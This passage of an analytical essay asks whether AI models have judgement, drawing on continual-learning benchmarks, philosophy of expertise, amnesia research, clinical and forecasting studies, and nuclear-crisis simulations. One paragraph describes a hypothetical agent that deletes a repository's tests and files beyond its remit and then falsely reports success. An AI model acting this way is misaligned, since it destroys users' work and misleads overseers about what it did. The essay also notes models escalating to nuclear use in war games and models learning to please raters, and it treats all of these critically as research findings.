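Forty questions may be too few to show the full benefit of experience. In *Measure Learning at Steady State* (Bajaj, 2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 answered 174 questions about a database of Formula 1 results. On the last 40 questions, the version called Luna needed about one query per question with its full history and about five without it. But it answered only 13 correctly with the history, against 10 or 11 without. The other version, Terra, improved more, from 9 correct answers without the history to 19 with it.

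Keeping the history reduced the number of queries but raised the cost of Luna's whole run from about $4.50 to $9.92. By the end, the history had grown to about 95,000 tokens, and the model had to process it again for every question. Compaction kept the history short and the number of queries low, but raised the cost further, to $12.73, partly because writing the summaries took extra calls. Each history condition ran only once per model, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

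Real work also mixes different kinds of task. Philip and colleagues shuffled tasks from the six domains together with 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, and tested four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When all the tasks shared one history, the average gain was only 1.5 per cent. They then had a language model sort the tasks into separate histories, without telling it which domain each task came from, and the gain rose to 22.2 per cent. When that model could also choose a memory method for each group, the gain was 28.0 per cent.

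This is strong evidence that experience helps mainly when the system applies it to related work, as Cheng and colleagues found when they sorted repair skills by type of program. But part of the improvement may have come from the sorted system being able to keep more of its experience, since each separate history could hold 100,000 tokens, while the shared history was limited to 100,000 in total.

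### Five levels of the same job

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders" for jobs in fields such as finance, law and engineering. Each ladder has five assignments, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next. In one ladder, a chip team is using an old version of a processor design. The agent has to review the cost of upgrading, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fix to the old design, check its security and write a notice for customers. Each assignment draws on the ones before it.

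A separate agent marks each submission against a checklist, and a submission passes only if it satisfies every item. Of the 17 combinations of model and harness tested, Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. In another run, agents that failed a level were told which category of requirement they had missed and could revise their work once. The same system then passed 47.7 per cent of levels and finished 28 ladders (23.3 per cent). Across the 17 combinations, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

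These scores do not show how much the agents learned from earlier assignments, because the researchers ran no version without memory. They acknowledge that resetting the harness before each ladder would be a separate experiment. Even the 5.3 points reflect the combined effect of the feedback and a second attempt.

A simple calculation shows how little the headline figures reveal about learning. Imagine a system that learns nothing and has a 75 per cent chance of passing any level it reaches. It would finish 0.75⁵, or 23.7 per cent, of the ladders. Levels it never reached would count as failures, so the share of levels it passed would be

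(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 = 0.458

Both results are very close to those of the best real system. Counting only the levels it reached, that system passed 86, 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent from the first level to the fifth, with no clear rise. The later checklists are about twice as long as the early ones, so a steady pass rate on this harder work may still be a sign of learning. But only agents that did well on the earlier levels reach the later ones, which could also keep the pass rate steady without any learning.

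The software around the model, called a harness, made a large difference. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 11.4 percentage points more levels using Hermes-Agent than using OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may have managed experience better, or it may just have been better at using files and applications.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

An assistant at work rarely gets a detailed checklist, but it may learn whether a customer was satisfied or how a colleague corrected its draft. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether such feedback is enough to teach a frozen model. They work for a company that sells the memory system they tested.

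The agent handled 97 requests from a simulated bank's customers and could search about 700 policy documents. It went through all the requests four times. After each conversation, it could write a lesson to its memory. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

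| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 |

A single bit of feedback raised Mistral's success rate to 1.6 times its original level, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. This is good evidence that a frozen agent can learn from ordinary feedback when the same situation recurs. However, the feedback always arrived and was always accurate, whereas feedback in most workplaces is much less reliable.

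The study is weaker evidence that lessons carry over to new situations. The agent attempted every request once before repeating any, so its memory was already filling up during the first round. If lessons from one request had helped with another, the agents with memory should have solved more requests in that round than the agent without it. Mistral solved 6 requests in the first round without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections, and these results are too close to tell apart. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the requests had little in common because each depended on its own rule.

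Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory does more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and each model also benefited from the other's notes. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9 per cent when it used notes written by Sonnet 5. But those notes came from the same 97 requests, so they could help another model even if each note applied to only one request. Having the answer was also not always enough, since even with corrections Mistral solved only 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without memory.

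### What each design can establish

The three tests define the "next task" differently, and only two of them include a run without memory.

| | *Continual Learning Bench* | *Continual Learning Exam* | *Learning on the Job* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next task | A new problem in the same domain | A new assignment in the same job | The same request in a new conversation |
| Run without memory | Yes | No | Yes |
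| What a high score shows | Earlier problems helped with new ones | The agent can complete long chains of work | Feedback helped when a case recurred |
| Main open question | Whether weight training would do better | How much of the score is learning | Whether lessons help with new cases |

Even when the gain with a full history is high, we can't tell from the gain alone which part of the history helped. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* by giving five agents short series of related machine-learning problems. One version of each agent kept its session and files between problems, and the other started each problem afresh. Both had 30 minutes per problem.

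Experience made the agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solutions from agents with experience scored an average of 24 points out of 100 higher than those from agents without it, mostly because agents with experience reached a working solution sooner. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. In the solutions finally submitted, only Sonnet 4.6 gained substantially from experience, scoring 7.6 points higher. The other four agents scored within a point of their results without experience.

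In a further experiment on energy forecasting, every agent started afresh but received written lessons. Some lessons came from earlier energy problems and others from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds improved the final result by a similar amount. If the only comparison had been with a run without memory, the improvement would have seemed to come from experience of energy forecasting, but general advice, or just a prompt to work more carefully, may have been enough. Most of these comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the small differences are uncertain.

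There is little evidence on the newest models. In late November, the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only its original 12 systems, and neither *Continual Learning Exam* nor Qin and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 with nine other models and includes a condition without memory. However, its agents replay unfamiliar environments, which is closer to practising one task than to using experience from one task on the next.

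The results of the missing tests are hard to predict. Newer models may learn more from experience, as they did on Epoch AI's board game between July and October, but they may also have less to gain from it. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the strongest models without experience, and their final results were slightly worse with it.

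## What is judgement, and does it depend on lived experience?

Solutions to the machine-learning problems in that experiment can be scored, but critics of language models worry most about decisions that no score settles in advance, such as whether to operate on a patient or attack a target. Many think these decisions need judgement, and that people acquire it by living with the results of their choices.

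### How people acquire judgement

Aristotle gives an early version of this view in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He calls the ability to deliberate well about how to act "practical wisdom", and says that it requires knowledge of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. People learn about particular cases through experience, which takes time, so the young can be good at mathematics but not practically wise. In subjects that rest on experience, they "merely use the proper language", and critics now say much the same about language models.

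In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe five stages through which such experience builds into expertise. Learning to drive can illustrate these stages.

| Stage | How the learner decides | At the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules that ignore the situation | Changes gear at a set speed |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses cues learned from examples | Listens to the engine as well |
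| Competent | Chooses a plan and works out which cues matter | Weighs speed, road surface and hurry before a bend |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then thinks about what to do | Feels that the car is too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees what matters and responds without deliberating | Eases off in time |

The Dreyfuses thought that competent learners begin to feel responsible for the outcome because they chose the plan, and that people who avoid this involvement stop improving. They also argued that the rule-based programs of their day would never become experts. That argument is weaker against language models, which learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

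Experience does not always produce expertise, though. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were excellent. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not.

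People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients himself and his predictions came true. Even real experts may be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and an expert's confidence is an unreliable sign of which tasks they do well.

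The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith sets a more demanding standard. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he contrasts judgement with "reckoning", the manipulation of whatever representations a system receives as input. He argues that a system with judgement must treat the world itself as the authority. For example, if his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, and he would look for the mistake. The system must also have something at stake and "give a damn", a phrase Smith takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

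In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell agrees with Smith that no approach to AI has begun to work out what building judgement would involve. But if the accountant's assistant sees an impossible month in one of Harrow's dates and concludes that it has the day and month in the wrong order, it passes a small version of the coffee-cup test, though this doesn't settle whether it cares. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) calls Smith's idea of judgement highly idealised. She argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence but gives less guidance than Smith thinks on when to use AI.

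### The case that models have no judgement

In a Scientific American essay, Quattrociocchi denies that models can form or revise beliefs, and asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. The doctor's explanations would be fluent, but patients would lose their trust once they learned where the knowledge came from.

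Quattrociocchi also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and gave reasons for their ratings. The models' ratings often matched the people's, but the people's reasons referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' reasons reflected patterns in language.

This is weak evidence about how either group reached its ratings, because people's explanations of their own judgements are unreliable too. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. The claim that a model cannot check its output against the world is also doubtful for agents. Most people would say that a programming agent revises a belief when it runs its code, sees it fail and changes its diagnosis.

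Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics, say the problem persists even when a model's outputs are "accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". Their objection is therefore to the process that produces an answer, so better scores could not refute it.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent text but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a person with a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions that catch mistakes, and a model considered without any of its surroundings. Astronomers can rely on a telescope, even though it perceives nothing, because they have procedures for checking what it produces. Cabitza and Colombo conclude that a model's lack of beliefs does not settle what part it can play in a well-run practice, though they do not conclude that models understand or can take responsibility.

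The critics' claim that models cannot withhold judgement, however, can be tested. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same statistical relationship in two settings. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models avoided unsupported causal conclusions in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. When asked for practical recommendations, they did so in only 7 to 18 per cent. The models could evidently withhold judgement, but they usually failed to when asked for advice, which is when caution matters most. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the size of the drop may have changed.

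John Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, makes a more practical version of the case in *From aye, aye to AI* (2026), where he compares language models with military doctrine. He points out that both compress a great deal of past experience. But an officer can trace doctrine to the people who wrote and approved it, and the commander must still decide how to apply it. A model can give a finished answer, so the commander may approve a decision without working through it. Harvey also says that a model's judgement doesn't change after training stops, even if the model can consult current databases. He concedes that a well-designed assistant could sharpen a commander's judgement by exposing assumptions and offering alternatives.

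### Judging by the quality of choices

The usual reply to these critics defines judgement functionally, as the ability to choose well in hard cases. On this view, a system that reliably does so has judgement, whatever happens inside it. People already assess one another roughly this way. Firefighters, for example, call a colleague an expert when they believe a fire would have spread less if that person had been in charge. Whether models have judgement would then depend on their measured performance in fields such as medicine and forecasting.

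Aristotle denies that someone who reaches the right action through false reasoning has deliberated well. A single good result may also be luck. Testing a system on many varied cases largely rules out luck, but a bad method can keep working until conditions change. If an assistant reads Harrow's dates correctly only because it always picks the later of two possible dates, it will pass every test until it gets an invoice where the earlier date is correct. The process therefore matters even to someone who cares only about results, because it affects how the system will handle untested cases.

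Another objection draws on Aristotle, for whom practical wisdom requires wanting the right things as well as reasoning well about how to get them. Someone who deliberately acts badly is therefore not wise, even though a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose may still be skilled. A functional test can partly address this objection by including cases where the instruction itself is the problem.

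In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) imagines an agent told to clean up a software repository. It deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, then reports success. The agent could carry out the instruction but did not recognise what it should have left alone. For Chang, wisdom means questioning a goal before pursuing it, by asking how long its consequences will last, whom they will affect and whether anyone can undo them.

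### From missing memory to missing judgement

Chang also comes closest to stating the popular argument about memory. An agent without persistent memory "lives in an artificial present", Chang writes, because it cannot carry a record of its failures from one episode to the next or learn why its earlier reasoning failed. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Critical decisions need judgement.
2. Judgement needs experience of the consequences of decisions.
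3. Language models accumulate no such experience.
4. Therefore, language models lack the judgement that critical decisions need.

Many critical decisions do not need judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas or other mechanical procedures. The procedures did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. In another study, a researcher built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the formulas almost always beat the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' habits more consistently. A formula can therefore do well without lived experience, but it needs many similar cases, a clear measure of success and stable conditions. The premise that critical decisions need judgement is therefore most plausible for unusual cases and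 changing situations.

Acquiring judgement usually requires experience of consequences, but not all of that experience has to be first-hand. Klein's fire commanders drew on "real and virtual experience", which included fires they had only imagined or talked about. Researchers interviewed nurses who could spot infections early, identified the cues they used and taught these to new nurses. A model that trains on case reports can learn from the consequences of other people's decisions in a similar way, although it will miss whatever nobody managed to write down.

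Models also learn from the results of their own attempts during reinforcement learning. If experience means being changed by the outcomes of one's decisions, this seems to count. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, this kind of learning should work well for programming, where results are clear and arrive quickly, and badly for military strategy, where real cases are rare and nobody can replay them. Training on human approval carries a risk like the typhoid doctor's, since a model may learn to produce answers people like and then receive approval for them.

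Smith would object that the model has nothing at stake, and the Dreyfuses might say that it lacks the involvement that drives human learning. In people, fear and regret direct attention to mistakes and make them memorable. Training can partly serve the same purpose without any feeling. Chang describes a method that penalises a model when its causal explanation is wrong, even if its answer earned a high reward. This is close to Aristotle's demand for sound reasoning. If stakes matter for another reason, critics need to explain which decisions would be worse without them.

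A frozen model accumulates no experience after its release, but a system that keeps notes or continues training does. Even so, a frozen model's weights may already contain the results of a great deal of practice, which would give it experience to draw on.

Chang's own conclusion that people can build some wisdom into a system in advance weakens the argument further. Odysseus similarly had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, because he knew their song would overpower him. A rule requiring the agent to ask before permanently deleting anything would have saved the repository's tests, even if the agent remembered no earlier disaster.

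### Judgement in people with amnesia

In *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who remembers his life up to an attack but cannot form new memories, so he relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Barak also mentions a real case, Henry Molaison, long known to researchers as H.M.

In 1953, when Molaison was 27, a surgeon removed parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could no longer remember what happened from day to day. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that his personality and general knowledge were unimpaired, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies. He could still improve at some tasks, such as tracing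 a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better at this over three days, although he never remembered doing it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* adds that he received verbal instructions each time. A frozen model needs its prompt in much the same way.

People with similar brain damage also keep some abilities that are closer to judgement than intelligence is. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they do about as well as other people at inferring what someone else believes and working out how events might have gone differently. They can also judge moral dilemmas, although McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that they were less willing than others to approve of harming one person to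 save several.

However, people with amnesia think of fewer solutions to open-ended problems, and researchers disagree about how well they learn from wins and losses. In one common test, people choose cards from several decks, some of which lose money in the long run. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) review the research in *Emotion-based learning* and conclude that this kind of learning can survive profound amnesia, whereas *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reports that amnesic patients perform differently from healthy people.

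These cases are good evidence that a person can exercise judgement without forming new lasting memories. They are weaker evidence that judgement can develop without lived experience, because Molaison had 27 years of ordinary experience before his operation. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a frozen model can exercise judgement only if its training played a role similar to that of his earlier experience. The hippocampus also helps people imagine scenes, so some of the patients' difficulties may come from losing that ability rather than from forgetting.

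### When conditions change after training

Molaison's good reasoning would not have made him a safe manager of a business, because he would have kept acting on facts that were no longer true. A frozen model has the same weakness. Suppose the accountant's assistant has to decide whether to ask about an ambiguous date. Let p be the chance that its reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking. It should ask when

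(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a mistake costs $1,000 and a question costs $10 of the accountant's time. If the assistant learned in training that 99.5 per cent of such clients use the standard order, the expected loss from not asking is $5, so the assistant is right to go ahead. Then a tenth of these clients change their format because of a new accounting package. The expected loss rises to $100 per invoice, but the assistant still acts as though it were $5. Its reasoning is as good as before, but it may repeat the mistake on every affected invoice.

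A note about the new package would fix this, but a frozen model working alone will not detect the change from its own past mistakes. The argument from memory therefore shows that a frozen model's judgement can go out of date without the model detecting it, but not that the model lacks judgement. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) similarly argues that planners must keep renewing their expertise as institutions and places change. Kahneman and Klein also want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement and to watch for changes in its environment.

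### Who answers for the decision

A system could choose well and keep its knowledge up to date without being accountable for its choices. Being accountable means that others can demand reasons, impose penalties and require amends. A surgeon who makes a reasonable decision that ends badly may have to explain it to the family and to a court. A model can produce an explanation, but it has no licence that could be revoked or money to pay compensation.

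The model's explanation may also be unreliable. In an article from the early days of reasoning models, the Modern War Institute describes an officer who worried about recommending an AI-generated plan to a commander without being able to say why it was the right one. The model could supply reasons on request, but nobody knew whether they were the real ones. The nurses could not explain their judgements at first either, but a nurse works under a licence and a supervisor, and the hospital is accountable for the care she gives.

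Better memory would help with only part of this. A log of what the system saw and did would let investigators reconstruct a decision, but it would not give the system anything to lose. Learning could make accountability harder. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which a machine that learns during use behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. A developer can more easily answer for a frozen model in this respect, because the developer can test the same version customers use.

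Cabitza and Colombo place responsibility with the people and institutions that use the model. Harvey also wants an identifiable person to be responsible for each decision. Naming someone is not enough if that person merely approves what the system proposes, and Kahneman and Klein note that operators become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. The right arrangement also depends on what the system does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between military systems that advise, those that recommend an action and those that carry one out. An officer can question a summary of intelligence before relying on it, but may have no chance to question a weapon that selects its own target.

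## How good are current models at consequential decisions?

Anyone responsible for a decision needs to know how far to trust a model's advice. Researchers have tested models on diagnosis, forecasting, simulated military crises and simple questions that most people get right. Each test covers only part of judgement, such as weighing evidence, matching confidence to accuracy, giving consistent answers, or noticing when a situation is not what it seems.

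### Diagnosing patients

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The oldest models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The newest were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Grok 4 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, which are now all about a year old or more.

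In each case, the model first lists the conditions the patient might have (a differential diagnosis). It then chooses tests, settles on a final diagnosis and plans the treatment. Most of this involves weighing evidence, and the first stage also requires keeping several possibilities open. The researchers ran every case three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 answers against the manual's key.

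According to Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group behind the study, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once it had all the relevant information. On differential diagnosis, failure rates often exceeded 80 per cent.

The second figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers counted any answer that was not completely right as a failure. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model classifies each one correctly 85 per cent of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is

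0.85¹⁰ = 0.197

so it fails 80 per cent of such questions while getting most of each list right. The gap between stages was much smaller in average accuracy. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, was only 5 percentage points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests. Neither measure shows how dangerous the mistakes were. Leaving out a rare skin condition and leaving out a heart attack count the same.

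The study's summary score needs similar care. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon and divide its area by that of a perfect pentagon. If r₁ to r₅ are the five accuracies, this comes to

(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

A model that is 88 per cent accurate in every area scores only 0.77, because the formula multiplies the accuracies of neighbouring areas. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64, although the models' average accuracies ranged from 81 to 90 per cent. The score also depends on the order in which the areas are arranged. A model with three perfect areas and two at 50 per cent scores 0.65 if the weak areas are next to each other and 0.60 if they are not. In practice this mattered little, because the score ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did.

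Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine their list of possible diagnoses. But they tested no clinicians, and they acknowledge that their study wasn't designed to compare the two. They also left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search, so the results probably understate what the same models could do. However, the cases are public, and some models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

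### Models against doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will improve a person's decisions.

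In work first released in December 2024, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the notes on fewer than 80 real emergency patients, at several points in each patient's care. At triage, when the notes contained the least information, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two thirds of cases, compared with about half for the two physicians. The model's lead was largest at this stage. Early diagnosis may be hard for everyone, so the weakness that Rao and colleagues found need not mean that doctors would do better.

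Doctors still had an advantage on a test that measures only how well people judge how far new evidence should shift a view. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a blood clot in the lung, then learns of a finding that is three times as common in people with a clot as in people without one. The odds of a clot triple from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability rises to 43 per cent. Doctors rarely have such exact numbers, so in this test, called a script concordance test, they rate from −2 to +2 how much a new finding weakens or supports a diagnosis.

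Each answer earns credit in proportion to how many of a panel of experienced doctors chose it. If six of ten panel members choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, then +1 earns a full mark, 0 earns half a mark and +2 earns a sixth. In 2025 Liam McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 of these questions. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68 per cent. The models often matched or beat medical students, but not senior trainees or experienced physicians. They also chose extreme ratings too often, treating modest clues as decisive, which is a failure both to calibrate and to weigh evidence properly. The test measures agreement with experts, who may sometimes be wrong about the patient.

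Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 patient visits. Some clinicians had software in which a model checked their decisions and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in that group. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. This is encouraging evidence for using a model to check clinicians' decisions, although OpenAI had an interest in the result. It shows little about how well the model would make the decisions itself.

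All of these studies used models that newer ones surpassed long ago. The gap on script concordance tests may have closed, but no result cited here shows that it has.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting contests are a cleaner test of judgement under uncertainty than published medical cases, because a model may have read about those cases in training but can't have read the answer to a question about next month. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how often eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about where it was heading. Scoring their predictions is a way to find out which of them, if any, to believe.

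A common method for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance, and is right about that, can expect

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

Claiming to be certain would raise the expected score to 0.20, so honesty pays.

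The score depends on more than calibration. If 30 per cent of events in a contest happen, someone who answers "30 per cent" to every question is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, and their forecasts don't help a decision-maker tell which events are more likely. To do better, a forecaster has to find evidence that separates the likely events from the unlikely ones.

A score also means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that predicting every sunrise correctly would impress nobody, so the only fair test is to match forecasters against each other. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question it is

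100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the AI systems gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the humans gave. If an event happens after the AI systems said 60 per cent and the humans said 75, the AI systems score −22.

### A contest win and a tie

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines. In the spring of 2026, an AI system came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won.

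De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with one of the AI companies involved, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, but he compares such results to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

Metaculus also runs a stricter contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome, relative to the probability the professionals gave. This conversion applies most directly to yes-or-no questions.

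| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer result was a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either side could still have a real lead of up to about 6 points. The data are not compatible with the 20-point lead that people had a year earlier.

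Human professional forecasters took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team made it perform worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In the spring round, professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, while bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which keep the same model and prompt for a whole season. The best of these came 18th out of 173 in the spring. It searched the news for each question but had no way to learn from its earlier forecasts, so fairly good forecasting does not seem to need lasting memory. The bots that beat it may well have benefited from their makers' experience, since entrants could improve their software during the season.

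De Neufville's explanation partly supports the critics. He thinks models have worse judgement than people because they lack the sense people get from life experience of how things tend to go. But he also thinks human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do. An AI system can look up how often similar events happened in the past and read almost everything relevant. For one question, an agent worked through election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's electoral board. If he is right, these contests show that research can replace some judgement. That helps anyone who needs a forecast, but the contests are weaker evidence of how well models would handle problems with no records to search.

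### What the contests leave out

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the people and the newest models did not answer the same questions at the same time.

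Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a system could do well by copying that price. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the argument, but an independent analysis gives it some support. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. On these questions, parity may mean only that the best people and the best machines both stay near the market price.

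Good Judgment also complains that the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far, are too easy to answer from past records. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data.

Decisions also require conditional forecasts. A minister considering sanctions needs to know what will happen if the government imposes them and what will happen if it does not. Only one of these will take place, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, and lists conditional forecasts first among the problems that remain. The contests are strong evidence that AI systems can weigh public information and assign sensible probabilities to events, but much weaker evidence that they could choose between policies.

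### Simulated military crises

A choice between war and peace has no answer key, so researchers watch what models do in simulations and, where possible, what people do in the same position. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model could choose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

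At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games. Full strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. The models reasoned skilfully about their opponents' beliefs and possible bluffs.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. A human leader might reasonably act differently under a deadline too, so this is not simply inconsistency. But a model needs close supervision if its advice switches between restraint and nuclear war depending on how someone describes the timetable.

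No people played Payne's games, and a person who knew that nobody would die might also have resorted to nuclear weapons. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts in teams to handle a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI models simulate the same teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

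Lamparth also tested consistency directly, with Aryan Shrivastava and Jessica Hullman. They gave five models the same crises repeatedly and compared the meaning of the models' written recommendations. All five gave inconsistent advice. For most, rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the advice more than the ordinary randomness in a model's output did.

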